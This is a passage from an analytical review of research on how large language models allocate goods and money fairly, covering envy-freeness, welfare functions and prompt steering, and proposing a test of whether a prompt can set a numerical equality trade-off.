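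*Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models* (Cookson, Ebadian and Shah, 2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024, to divide indivisible goods "fairly" among other people, so the models had no stake in the outcome. A typical problem had five people and fifteen goods, and the prompt listed how much each person valued each good. Full envy-freeness is often impossible with indivisible goods, so the main fairness measure was envy-freeness up to one good (EF1), which allows one person to envy another if removing some single good from the other's bundle would end the envy.

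Both measures have a maximum of 100 percent. An EF1 figure of 35 percent means that, in the worst-treated pair, one person values their own bundle at 35 percent of the value they place on the other's after that removal.

| Allocator | EF1 | Total value, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35% | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% | 94% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 17% | 94% |
| Algorithm that maximises Nash welfare | 100% | 86% |

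The models gained six to eight points of total value over the Nash algorithm and lost at least 64 points of EF1. This is much better evidence of a utilitarian tendency than the mayor's task, because the models did achieve the higher total for which they were apparently giving up equality. The tendency was strongest when some people's valuations were much higher overall than others'. The models gave those people more, and EF1 fell rapidly. The models came closer to EF1 on 4,835 real problems from Spliddit, a website for dividing goods where everyone has the same 1,000 points to spread over them.

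I am less confident in the utilitarian reading because the models had to return only the allocation, without any reasoning. A model can maximise the total one good at a time, by giving each good to whoever has the highest number next to it, whereas EF1 requires keeping track of whole bundles. Some of the apparent preference for total value may just be the models using the easiest procedure.

### Judging one's own share

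*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tests how models respond to a division someone else has made. Each model played one of four pirates sharing ten items, and either said whether its share was acceptable or chose between keeping its bundle and swapping with another pirate. The researchers gave each model the same questions, in the same order, as 150 human participants, which produced about 1,500 answers per model. The models include GPT-5.6-Terra, the only 2026 model in any of these four studies.

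Some of the divisions gave the pirate at least a quarter of the treasure's value by its own valuation, and others met a weaker standard that allows slightly less. When participants could see only their own bundle, people accepted 80 percent of these shares and GPT-5.6-Terra accepted 33 percent. When they could see everyone's bundles, people accepted 86 percent and GPT-5.6-Terra accepted 19 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro's figures were almost identical. The models probably accepted fewer shares with the full view because they could often see a bundle they valued more than their own. Most models accepted envy-free divisions more often than people did, and accepted all other kinds less often.

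In one version of the swapping task, participants also knew how much the other pirates valued their own bundles. When a swap would leave neither side worse off, every model made it more than 80 percent of the time, while people made it less than half the time. But most models never made a swap that helped another pirate and left themselves worse off, and a substantial fraction of people did.

A strict standard of fairness can hurt the person an agent negotiates for. Han and colleagues point out that an exactly fair division of indivisible goods often doesn't exist, so an agent that holds out for one may refuse a deal that person would have been happy with.

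### Why the defaults differ

The four studies gave models quite different decisions:

| Study | Role of the model | What there is to divide | What equality costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* | Mayor with no share | Paid tasks, twelve workers | Output, at rates the model has to learn |
| Cook and colleagues | Player who can keep the pot | Money, two players | Nothing in total, but half of the model's own money |
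| Cookson and colleagues | Outside allocator | Indivisible goods, usually five people | Total value, at rates stated in the prompt |
| Han and colleagues | One of four recipients | Ten indivisible items | The model only accepts, refuses or swaps |

The last column probably explains most of the apparent conflict between even splits of money and uneven splits of goods. In the money game an even split doesn't reduce the total, so an even-handed allocator with any rho below 1 would choose it. The same allocator could still give most of the goods to the people who value them most. In the 100-unit example, an allocator with rho = 0.5 gives A 75 units. "Averse to inequality" and "favours total value" can therefore describe the same welfare function. Having these models split money between two other people, one of whom gets three times as much from each dollar, would test this directly.

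Divisibility matters too, because money has an obvious equal split and a set of unlike goods usually doesn't. Cookson and colleagues found an exception when there were as many goods as people. The models were then much more likely to give everyone the same number of goods, even when this lowered the total value. With twice as many goods as people, this tendency mostly disappeared. Perhaps models choose an equal count when one is easy to see and otherwise rely on the numbers in the prompt.

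Assigning paid work involves considerations that dividing a pot of money doesn't. A reader of the mayor prompt could reasonably think that the tasks exist for the town's benefit and that the commissions are secondary. The mayor also has to discover who is productive, while the goods problems state every valuation. These differences would explain why models captured over 90 percent of the available total in the goods problems but, in most cases, about half or less of the efficiency rule's ROI in the mayor task.

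Giving a model a stake in the outcome has less predictable effects. Hosseini and Khanna's models changed their allocations when they were recipients themselves, but the direction of the change seems to depend on the decision. Most of Cook and colleagues' models gave away about half of a pot they could have kept, while Han and colleagues' models almost never gave up anything. In the pirate study, three models' written reasoning varied with the question, which may help explain the difference. When the question was whether to swap, and the division wasn't envy-free, 65 to 97 percent of their answers were based on the model's own payoff. When the question was whether the share was acceptable, they mostly applied a fairness standard.

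### What moves the default

The wording of the role had a large effect in the money game. Mistral Small 3.1 offered about 44 percent when the prompt told it to be player A, about 16 percent when the prompt addressed it directly as a participant, and about 1 percent when it was advising player A. Llama 4 Scout offered roughly 45 percent as a player and 1 percent as an adviser. The low offers may be sensible for an adviser, who works for player A and has no sign from the prompt that A wants to be generous. Testing a model as a player may therefore reveal little about how it acts for a principal.

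Cook and colleagues then disguised the game. In one version, a currency trader decides how large a discount to offer an institutional buyer, and the trader's payoffs have the same structure as player A's. Both Llama 4 models' offers fell to zero. The disguise changed more than the labels, because the original prompt states what B receives, while the trading version leaves the model to work out the buyer's gain and gives no hint that anyone should care about it. The researchers also needed a lot of trial and error to find disguises that worked.

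Personas had much less effect. Cook and colleagues gave the models 60 fictional identities, with details such as age, occupation and home city. The choice of persona explained about two-thirds of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but less than 6 percent for each of the other models. Those models' offers tended to stay near even while the justifications changed. For example, Mistral Small 3.1, playing an accountant, offered 45 percent and cited professional values. Han and colleagues found no consistent effect from generous or selfish personas.

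For finer control, Cook and colleagues used control vectors, also called steering vectors. They recorded the difference in the model's activity between prompts that called it "rationally optimizing" and prompts that called it "fair and equitable", then added multiples of that difference while the model played. This moved offers towards zero or towards half, depending on the direction. At extreme strengths, even Gemma 3 made offers close to half.

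In the simulated town, the researchers tried four additions to the mayor's prompt on ten of the models. Two of them, a threat and a temptation, began "You must be fair to ensure the welfare of each member". The threat then added a warning of dismissal, and the temptation added a promise of a stronger position as mayor. Each raised fairness by 0.08 on average, equivalent to about one more member sharing the work, and lowered ROI by 6 to 7 points. Two softer appeals, to justice and to the team's shared values, raised fairness by only 0.02 to 0.03. The effects varied widely by model. The threat raised Claude Sonnet 4's fairness from 0.48 to 0.70, while the temptation lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's from 0.47 to 0.39.

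*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* takes this as evidence that models respond more to concrete consequences than to moral arguments. But the threat and the temptation both include a direct order to be fair, which the softer appeals lack. No prompt contained the order alone, so the models may simply have followed it. None of the four prompts specified how equal the allocation should be, so the shifts show that the default can be moved but not that it can be moved to a chosen level of equality.

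The same paper reports that models become more utilitarian when their answers must be short, but in its detailed results, shorter answers made the allocations less equal without making them more efficient. With reasoning limited to one short sentence, inequality rose for eight of nine models. ROI rose for five and fell for four, and its average fell from about 55 to 54. The column headings in these results appear to be wrong, but the columns can be identified by matching their figures to the Gini coefficients, ROI and output lengths elsewhere in the paper. The abstract of the version published in July 2026, also titled *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, still describes most models as utilitarian and easy to persuade but no longer mentions output length.

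Some changes had little effect. When Cookson and colleagues replaced the people and objects in their problems with siblings and heirlooms, or with corporate teams and machines, the models' allocations barely changed. Listing the valuations by good instead of by person made Claude and Gemini slightly more efficient, though the paper's introduction and results section contradict each other on whether it made them more or less fair. Han and colleagues swapped the pirates for siblings, competitors or refugees and found no consistent effect.

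So the story around a decision may matter less than the decision the model has to make. Disguising a division as a trade changes the apparent problem, but replacing objects with heirlooms does not. There are exceptions to this pattern. Becquey and colleagues got different answers by starting their search from a different end, and in the pirate study, replacing "acceptable" with "fair" lowered acceptance rates, though it affected the models with the most advanced reasoning less. GPT-5.6-Terra's answers also changed less than people's when the question changed from accepting a share to swapping it. Its rate of treating divisions as fair fell from 30 to 26 percent, while the human rate fell from 73 to 31 percent.

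Cookson and colleagues also changed the goal they gave the models. When the prompt defined EF1 and asked for it as a fairness criterion, all three models' allocations became fairer, but fairness still declined as people's valuations grew further apart. The researchers then posed the same requirement as a bare combinatorial problem, without mentioning fairness or allocating goods. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro now maintained their level of EF1 as the problems got harder, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet continued to favour total value. Cookson and colleagues suggest that the word "fair" leads a model to apply its existing notions of fairness, which conflict with the stated criterion. However, a conventional algorithm already satisfies EF1 every time, and the main reason to use a language model instead is that it might take into account the situation the goods came from, which the bare problem leaves out.

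## Whether naming a principle in the prompt produces the matching allocation

A prompt can express a principle in roughly three ways: by giving the model a role ("you are an equality-minded person"), naming the principle ("follow maximin"), or stating a decision rule ("make the lowest welfare level as high as possible"). A role leaves the most to interpretation. In the 100-unit example, an equality-minded person could reasonably choose 50/50, which equalises units, or 25/75, which equalises welfare. Naming maximin specifies 25/75 if the model knows the term, and the decision rule specifies it even if the model doesn't.

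Published tests often combine naming a principle with other instructions, such as a definition of it. The results also depend a lot on whether the model chooses between given allocations or has to construct one.

### Choosing between two payoffs

The most favourable evidence comes from Charness and Rabin's games in which player B picks one of two divisions of money between B and player A. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, ran six of these games 100 times each on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek. The models played first without any instruction about values, then with one of three instructions: "You only care about fairness between players", "You only care about the total payoff of both players", or "You only care about your own payoff".

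Without an instruction, Llama 3 leaned towards selfishness and the other three leaned towards the higher total. When given an instruction, all four mostly chose the matching option, and Horton and colleagues describe the agreement as almost perfect. When told to care about the total, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all 100 runs of every game.

The main exceptions came from DeepSeek and Llama 3, which did not make the expected choice in one game when told to care about fairness. In that game, the choice is between 800 for A and 200 for B, or nothing for either. Horton and colleagues count the smaller gap as fair, so they expected the models to choose nothing for either. Every human in the original experiment chose the 800 and 200. This doesn't seem like much of a failure, because "fairness" could mean shrinking the gap or looking after whoever has less, and maximin favors giving B 200 rather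 than 0. The other two instructions don't have this ambiguity, since each amounts to a decision rule.

Choosing between two options is also a fairly easy test, because different principles often select the same one. Another of Charness and Rabin's games offers either 300 for A and 600 for B, or 700 for A and 500 for B. The second option has the higher total, the smaller gap and the higher minimum, so only a selfish B would choose the first. The model also has a stake in all of these games, so it isn't an impartial allocator.

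Earlier models responded to much vaguer instructions, though only loosely. Phelps and Russell (2025), in *The machine psychology of cooperation*, gave three 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 roles such as a "selfless philanthropist" or a "ruthless equities trader", none of which mentioned payoffs. In a dictator game and a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the altruistic and cooperative roles gave or cooperated most, the selfish and competitive ones least, and the controls fell in between. This is the expected order, but only three of the ten more detailed hypotheses had convincing support. The instructions for the dictator game may also have made the altruistic roles harder to follow than the selfish ones, because they told every role that the object was to earn money for itself. Phelps and Russell add that in Horton's first experiments, instructions about values had no effect on the older versions of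 GPT-3.

### How much a stated rule adds to a role

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IDEEA*, compare roles and rules directly. They mainly study steering through a model's internal activity, but include two kinds of prompt for reference. The weak prompt gives a role, such as "Imagine that you are an equality-minded person". The strong prompt describes what such a person does, in this case prioritise minimising the payoff gap between the players. Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, made 1,200 choices under each prompt, again between two divisions of money in which it had a share.

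| What the prompt asks for | No instruction | Role | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small payoff gap | 0.085 | 0.522 | 0.798 |
| A high total payoff | 0.086 | 0.468 | 0.781 |
| A high payoff for oneself | 0.557 | 0.547 | 0.680 |
| An advantage over the other player | 0.256 | 0.578 | 0.674 |

The scores are coefficients that Wang and colleagues fitted to the choices, so 0.798 doesn't mean that about 80 percent of the choices were right. Still, the rule scored higher than the role on every row. For equality, the role raised the score by about 0.44, and replacing it with the rule added another 0.28. For the total payoff, the gains were 0.38 and 0.31. The role for that row was "a social-welfare-oriented person", which could describe someone who favours any of the welfare functions in this field. Part of the gain from the rule may therefore come from specifying that this person maximises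 the total.

The role of a self-interested person had essentially no effect, perhaps because the model already tended to act self-interestedly. Wang and colleagues also report average improvements of 271.5 percent for roles and 459.5 percent for rules, but these figures are so large mostly because two of the starting scores were close to zero.

They call the strong prompt an artificial upper bound because it tells the model the criterion they use to score its choices. That is reasonable for comparing it with steering methods that never mention the trait. But anyone who deploys an agent to allocate things wants to tell it the criterion, so for them the strong prompt is just a clear instruction. Its scores come from one small model and one wording, and a larger model or a better-worded rule could score higher.

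### Constructing an allocation

Hosseini and Khanna set a harder task. They took ten problems from an experiment by Herreiner and Puppe (2007), each with two or three people and three to six indivisible goods. Three of the problems also have a little money to divide. The prompt lists each person's value for each good, allows the model to throw goods away, and asks for the allocation it considers fairest. The model answers freely, and a second prompt asks it to put that answer into a fixed format. The researchers put each problem to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro 100 times. (The human participants had all ten problems in one questionnaire, while the models saw one at a time, so the comparison isn't exact.)

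People gave an allocation with the smallest possible gap in 31 percent of answers, compared with 6 to 9 percent for the models. People maximised the total in 12 percent of answers, compared with 17 to 36 percent for the models. GPT-4o was close to people on envy-freeness (41 percent against 44) and maximin (33 against 34).

Asking for a "fair" allocation moved the models away from utilitarian answers, though not to the answers people gave. When Hosseini and Khanna instead asked for an allocation that was "acceptable by all" or "most desirable", or just for "an allocation", the models maximised the total more often and produced fewer envy-free divisions.

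They then replaced the request for fairness with specific principles, using four problems for each. In the persona prompt, they told the model that it cared about the principle. In the objective prompt, they made the principle the task. For example, they asked for the allocation in which the worst-off person's value is highest, and added the name "Max-Min". The table gives the average percentage of answers that satisfied the principle across the four problems, with the persona result first and the objective result second.

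| Principle | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 67 → 48 | over 99 → 95 | 65 → 71 | 68 → 63 |
| Maximin | 37 → 48 | 31 → 62 | 16 → 27 | 5 → 12 |
| Envy-freeness | 26 → 34 | 25 → 28 | 20 → 15 | 6 → 6 |
| Exact equality | 18 → 17 | 3 → 5 | 4 → 1 | 1 → 2 |

Hosseini and Khanna see little qualitative difference between personas and objectives. That seems right for envy-freeness and equality, but not for maximin, where stating the objective helped all four models and doubled Claude's rate. They also say that every model maximised the total in a majority of answers with both kinds of prompt. In their own figures, though, GPT-4o's average fell to 48 percent when the prompt stated the objective, so a more explicit instruction isn't always better.

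The clearest case of steering is the problem with three goods and two people from the discussion of dictator tests, where (80, 40) has the highest total and (45, 65) the highest minimum. When the objective was the total, Claude chose (80, 40) in all 100 answers, Gemini and Llama 3 in 99 each, and GPT-4o in 88. When it was maximin, Claude chose (45, 65) in 87, GPT-4o in 71, Gemini in 40 and Llama 3 in 31. All four models can therefore follow an instruction to maximise the total in this problem, but only Claude and GPT-4o reliably follow one to maximise the minimum.

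Some percentages in the table overstate the effect of the prompt because they include answers a model would have given anyway. On one problem, 70 percent of Claude's answers were envy-free under both the persona and the objective. But at least 77 percent were already envy-free when the prompt asked only for the fairest allocation, so the instruction had no visible benefit there.

### Why the equality figures are so low

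Exact equality is an unusual target for a welfare function. In three of the four problems used to test it, another available allocation leaves somebody better off than the equal one and nobody worse off. In one of them, an agent can give three people values of 45 each, or 52, 48 and 51. Every welfare function in the power-mean family ranks the second allocation higher. A model that avoids (45, 45, 45) when prompted for exact equality is failing to follow the prompt, but the same tendency would help it if the prompt had specified maximin.

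The fourth problem is different, because equality costs nothing there. It has three goods and 5 units of money, and the values are as follows:

| | Good A | Good B | Good C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Person 2 | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Person 3 | 50 | 5 | 45 |

If person 1 gets A, person 2 gets B and all the money, and person 3 gets C, everyone ends up with 45. No other allocation gives everyone at least 45, because anyone left without a good would have at most 5, and every other way of giving each person one good leaves somebody with less than 45. The equality and maximin objectives therefore have the same solution here, unless the model discards goods or money to make people equal.

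GPT-4o found an equal allocation in 37 percent of answers when the objective was equality, well above its rates of 3 to 16 percent on the other three problems. It found the maximin allocation in 40 percent of answers when the objective was maximin. Claude gave the maximin allocation in 77 percent of answers when that was the objective, but satisfied the equality objective in only 2 percent. When the prompt instead told Claude that it cared about maximin, it gave the maximin allocation in 8 percent of answers. When asked for the fairest allocation, Claude never gave the maximin one, although 55 percent of people did.

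Claude could find the right division, but whether it did depended on how the prompt described it. Perhaps "raise the lowest value" suggests a procedure (give everyone a good they like, then use the money to top up whoever has least), while "make all the values equal" only describes the result. This explanation is a guess, since the test used one problem and one wording of each objective. Still, two instructions with the same correct answer can produce very different success rates, so a low score for one wording is weak evidence that a model can't follow the principle behind it.

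### Picking from a menu

Horton and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, which followed instructions far better in that experiment, so better models alone don't explain the difference. One likely reason is that choosing between two finished divisions only requires comparing them, while even a problem with three people and four goods has 256 possible allocations, including those that discard goods.

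Hosseini and Khanna tested the format directly by listing four or five allocations for each of five problems and asking which was fairest. Most of the options were the allocations that people had proposed most often. GPT-4o now chose the exactly equal option in more than 60 percent of answers to each problem, and Claude did so in more than 70 percent for every problem except the one with money. Gemini still chose it in under 2 percent of answers and Llama 3 in under 1 percent. Gemini usually chose the allocation with the highest total.

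A second menu contained only unequal allocations. In the version without money, GPT-4o picked the allocation with the smallest gap 89 times out of 100, and Claude did so 73 times. Gemini picked the one with the largest gap 93 times, and Llama 3 did so 73 times. The allocation with the largest gap also had by far the highest total, so Gemini and Llama 3 may have been maximising the total and ignoring the gap.

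Hosseini and Khanna read the menu results as showing that GPT-4o's and Claude's preferences are closer to people's than the allocations the models construct would suggest. That may be true on average, but both models can favor equality more than people do. When the alternatives were (45, 45, 45) and (52, 48, 51), both chose the equal division more than 80 percent of the time. Only 9 percent of people had proposed that division, while half had proposed (52, 48, 51), which is better for everybody. No welfare function in the power-mean family can explain the models' choice. Someone who wants maximin and asks for "the fairest option" from a menu could therefore get an allocation that is worse for the worst-off person.

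The menu prompts didn't tell the models which principle to apply, so they don't show whether a stated rule would correct this. The natural next experiment would give the models both a welfare function and a list of allocations to choose from. The two-option games suggest the models would do fairly well, at least when the prompt states a rule and not just a value like fairness.

Describing the options changed the models' choices even without an instruction to follow a principle. When Hosseini and Khanna explained which fairness notions each option satisfied, Claude's most common choice changed to a maximin allocation in three of the five problems, and Llama 3's changed to an equal allocation in four. The researchers suspect that the models were reacting to keywords such as "maximin" and "equitable". If so, labelling the options could interfere with an instruction to follow some other principle.

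A worked example had mixed effects. The researchers showed the models a small problem with its fair and efficient allocations, then asked for the fairest allocation in a new problem. In one problem, where the equal allocation also achieves the highest possible minimum, the example raised the share of equal answers to 44 percent for Claude and 28 percent for GPT-4o. In a similar problem, where the equal allocation has a lower minimum than another allocation, Claude still never chose it and GPT-4o chose it 3 percent of the time.

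Small changes in format also mattered. Asking for the answer in a fixed data format in the first prompt, rather than in a second one, changed the most common allocation in three of the ten problems for GPT-4o and seven of the ten for Claude. In one problem, Gemini gave the same allocation 99 times out of 100 in this format, but only 7 times after the researchers shuffled the order of the goods. These tests asked for the fairest allocation. A precise rule might make models less sensitive to format, which would be worth testing because software agents often have to answer in a fixed format.

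### Stated principles in newer work

The models in these allocation tests date from 2024, and 2026 work on stated principles has mostly measured something other than allocations. *Silent Arbitration* (2026), for example, measures changes in what a model says. One of its prompts names act-utilitarianism and tells the model that the right action produces the greatest total well-being and that everyone's welfare counts equally. This prompt belongs to one of eight pairs of opposed personas, some of which have nothing to do with ethics, such as a homebody and a social butterfly. The choice of persona strongly changed the answers, with the averages for the two personas in a pair differing by 2.58 to 3.76 points on a scale from −2 to +2.

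Even a prompt in utilitarian language may not determine the allocation if it gives no welfare numbers. In an example from *Incoherent by Design?* (2026), two prompts about dividing resources between library branches both focus on utility and efficiency. One response defends giving resources to small rural branches on the egalitarian grounds of equal access and social justice, while the other suggests that a utilitarian might favour the busiest branches. But a utilitarian could also favour the rural branches, because an internet connection may do more good in a village that has none than in a city with plenty, so the conclusion alone can't show whether the model followed the principle.

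Numbers don't help much if every principle selects the same outcome. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) defines utilitarian, Rawlsian and Nash welfare for the outcomes of two-player games, but mainly reports the utilitarian results because the three functions largely agree. One exception is Chicken, a game in which each player wants the other to back down. Mutual cooperation there often has the same total payoff as an outcome where one player gives way, but the Rawlsian and Nash functions select only mutual cooperation. The general agreement makes outcomes easier to score, but it would make the games a poor test of which function a model had followed. Hosseini and Khanna's three-good problem is a much better test, and repeating it on 2026 models, with and without a menu, would take only a few hundred short queries per model.

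## Whether a prompt can set a numerical trade-off

A welfare function specifies how strongly to favor equality, which an instruction like "Care about equality" does not. In the 100-unit example, rho = −1 gives A about 37 units and rho = −3 gives A about 30. A model that gives A 30 units under both instructions is favoring equality but not adjusting to the value of rho.

The closest strict tests found concern medical decisions rather than distributive ones. They are still informative because diagnosis also involves trading one kind of harm against another, and a prompt can specify the relative weight of the two harms as a number.

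### Recovering the costs behind a diagnosis

*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested four model configurations from 2025: GPT-5 with high reasoning, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The cases covered structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. The researchers described a patient and asked the model for the probability that they had the condition. In a separate conversation, they asked the model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

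They needed both answers because a decision depends on beliefs as well as penalties. Suppose the penalty is 5 for a missed illness, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for deferring. For a patient with a 30 percent chance of illness, the expected penalty is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 for ruling it out, 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for diagnosing it, and 0.5 for deferring, so deferring is best. With these penalties, the best choice is to rule out the illness below 10 percent, defer between 10 and 50 percent, and diagnose it above 50 percent.

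The costs can also be inferred from the probabilities at which a model switches. If it switches at 10 and 50 percent, a missed illness must cost five times as much as a false alarm, and deferring must cost half as much as a false alarm. Real choices are noisier than this, so Yamin and colleagues fitted the costs with a logit model like the one for estimating rho. Only the ratios between costs are meaningful, because doubling every cost and the noise leaves the predictions unchanged.

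An obvious weakness is that a model's reported probability may differ from the one it uses to decide. The fitted ratios were fairly robust to such errors. When the prompt specified no costs, random noise that shifted the reported probabilities by about 10 percent on average changed the median ratios by at most 2.5 percent.

### How often the stated costs took hold

Yamin and colleagues then put numerical costs in the prompt and fitted the model's costs again. They measured how far the ratio moved from its old value toward the target on a logarithmic scale, where 0 means no movement and 1 means it reached the target exactly. If the ratio starts at 2 and the target is 8, ending at 4 scores 0.5. Scores between 0.8 and 1.2 count as on target, which in this example means ending between about 6.1 and 10.6.

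The ratios usually moved in the right direction, but by very different amounts. GPT-5 with high reasoning was the most likely to reach the target ratio, though its ratio moved the wrong way in 12.5 percent of settings. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5's ratio moved the wrong way in 25 percent of settings, and it was the most likely to undershoot. DeepSeek R1's ratio was the most likely to move the wrong way, and Llama 4 Scout's was the most likely to overshoot. Ratios moved the wrong way more often for the penalty on a missed illness than for the penalty on deferring.

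These categories partly depend on where a model starts. If it starts at 7 and the target is 8, only a result between about 7.8 and 8.2 counts as on target, and a drop to 6.9 counts as the wrong direction. Some of the failures may therefore be small misses by models that were already close to the target.

Yamin and colleagues also measured how much the prompt reduced the total cost of a model's decisions, judged by the stated costs and the patients' true conditions. They predicted the reduction by simulating a decision-maker with the model's reported probabilities and exactly the stated costs. The predicted and actual reductions had a correlation of 0.56, which rose to 0.91 when the simulation instead used the costs fitted after the prompt. They conclude that most of the shortfall came from models adopting the stated costs imperfectly, and much less from behaviour that no cost function could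 explain.

That seems broadly right, but 0.91 is somewhat inflated. The second simulation uses costs fitted to the same decisions whose effect it predicts, which gives it an advantage. A fairer check would fit the costs on half of the patients and predict the results for the other half.

### Asking the model what it values

An easier way to check steering would be to ask the model which trade-off it is making. However, Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, call the potential gap between models' stated and revealed preferences critical and understudied, and the gap was large in the diagnosis test. Yamin and colleagues asked each model for the relative costs of the errors and of deferring, then calculated how often its decisions matched those costs and how often they matched the fitted costs.

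| Model | Costs the model reported | Fitted costs, no instruction | Fitted costs, target in prompt | Fitted costs, model's own probability in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 77.4% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 77.3% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 76.7% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 73.7% | 94.5% |

Random guessing among the three possible decisions would match about a third of the time, so GPT-5's reported costs with minimal reasoning did worse than guessing. The models' reported costs generally overstated how much worse they treated a missed illness than a false alarm. Asking about a specific patient didn't reliably help either, raising Llama's match rate to 60.4 percent but lowering DeepSeek's to 32.4 percent.

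The comparison favours the fitted costs a bit, because the researchers fitted them to the decisions and some models deferred almost every time, which is easy to predict. The question also asked what the costs *should* be. A model could sincerely recommend one policy and act on another, much as a person might. Either way, the gap is a reason to judge an allocator by its divisions. (The third column of figures measures agreement with the costs fitted after steering, so 77 percent doesn't mean that a model obeyed the target 77 percent of the time.)

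As the last column shows, adding the model's own earlier probability estimate to the prompt made its decisions more consistent but also changed the fitted costs. Models deferred less, as if the cost of deferring had risen. Supplying the true probability had a similar effect. If true probabilities had only corrected the models' beliefs, a simulation with the old costs and the new probabilities should have predicted the benefit. Instead, its predictions had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual benefit, compared with 0.75 after the researchers refitted the costs.

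A prompt that changes the facts can therefore also change the apparent values. Similarly, an allocation test might produce different values of rho if one prompt describes people's needs in words and another lists their welfare as numbers, even when both prompts specify the same rho.

### Newer models and a wider range of targets

*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on emergency triage with newer models. The prompts stated in ordinary language how many times more or less serious it was to miss an emergency than to send someone to hospital unnecessarily, using seven ratios from 1:100 to 100:1. The researchers tested six models, each at three reasoning settings, on 1,248 versions of patient cases.

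The results were considerably better. The GPT and DeepSeek models tracked the stated ratio closely across most of the range when they could reason first, and GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely adjusted their trade-offs without reasoning. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted theirs in the right direction at every reasoning setting, but too little, especially at the extremes of the range.

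It's hard to say how much of the improvement comes from the models, because the task was also easier. A model only had to decide whether to refer the patient and couldn't defer.

Extreme trade-offs are also hard to measure. A model should refer a patient when the probability of an emergency is above 1/(1 + r), where r is how many times worse a missed emergency is than an unnecessary referral. That threshold is about 9 percent at 10:1 and 1 percent at 100:1, so the two instructions lead to different decisions only for patients whose probability of an emergency is between 1 and 9 percent. Similarly, few cases can distinguish one very negative value of rho from another.

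Yamin and colleagues got similar results when they stated the probability threshold directly. This makes it less likely that the models fell short mainly because they couldn't convert a ratio into a threshold.

### A version for rho

The split formula makes this kind of test fairly simple for a welfare function. With a general conversion rate k for A in place of 3, its logarithmic form is

log(x / (100 − x)) = s × log k, where s = rho / (1 − rho)

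A researcher can state a target, ask for the split at several values of k, and fit a straight line to the results. If the slope is s, then rho is s / (1 + s).

The prompt could give the formula for W, but a plain-language version would be closer to a ratio such as "ten times as serious". A small gain to someone at welfare level u raises W in proportion to u^(rho − 1). The same gain to someone at half another person's level therefore counts 2^(1 − rho) times as much, which is four times as much when rho = −1.

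| Specified rho | Weight on a gain at half the level | Slope s | Units to A, k = 1.5 | Units to A, k = 3 | Units to A, k = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1 | 60 | 75 | 86 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| −1 | 4 | −0.5 | 45 | 37 | 29 |
| −3 | 16 | −0.75 | 42 | 30 | 21 |
| Maximin limit | no limit | −1 | 40 | 25 | 14 |

More unequal rates are better for testing egalitarian targets, because the correct share for A changes by 15 units between rho = −1 and maximin at k = 6, but by only 5 at k = 1.5.

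The researcher would then plot the revealed slope against the specified one. A model that follows the number exactly produces points on the diagonal, and one unaffected by it produces a flat line. A line that rises too slowly would match what the Claude models did in triage. If every negative target produces something close to maximin, the model is responding to the number only as a label for "egalitarian". Detecting this requires at least two targets on the same side of the default, so comparing a utilitarian prompt with a maximin prompt isn't enough.

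Suppose a model splits evenly without instructions, and with a target of rho = −1 it gives A 45, 40 and 35 units at the three rates. The fitted slope is about −0.30, which is 60 percent of the way to the target slope of −0.5. The equivalent rho is about −0.43, which is 43 percent of the way to −1. The model undershoots on both scales, but other results could be classified differently depending on the scale. A slope of −0.42 would be 84 percent of the way and count as on target, while the equivalent rho of −0.72 would be 72 percent of the way and count as an undershoot. Slopes seem the better choice because they relate more directly to the units people receive, and the researcher should pick the scale before seeing the results.

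The rates should also favour each person in turn, so that a bias towards one person isn't mistaken for the wrong rho. Imagine that a model with a target of rho = −1 gives A 30 units when A has the threefold advantage and 55 when B has it. The first answer alone implies a rho of −3.4. The two together give a slope of about −0.48, or a rho of about −0.9, which is close to the target. They also show a bias against A, who would get 42 units at equal rates.

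Unwanted changes of this kind are a known problem in other steering tasks. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation (2025)* measures how models rewrite text towards stated goals, and distinguishes changing the requested quality by the wrong amount from changing other qualities. Larger and newer models came closer to the requested amount, but they still changed other qualities. One example is a request to Llama 3.3 70B to change a text's reading difficulty but not its formality, two qualities that tend to change together. A test of rho should therefore report not only the slope but also the bias towards either person, the noise and any units left over.

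### What should carry over from medicine

The finding most likely to transfer is probably that models get the direction right more often than the amount. Reasoning should also help with rho, since applying a stated rho takes more calculation than comparing a probability with a threshold. For the same reason, a model that tracks the stated costs well in triage may not track rho well. The medical costs only multiply probabilities, whereas rho is an exponent and the model has to find the best split among many.

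The allocation test is easier in one respect because the prompt can state the conversion rates, so the researcher doesn't have to infer the model's estimates of them. Most real allocations lack this advantage because an agent has to estimate how much each person would benefit.

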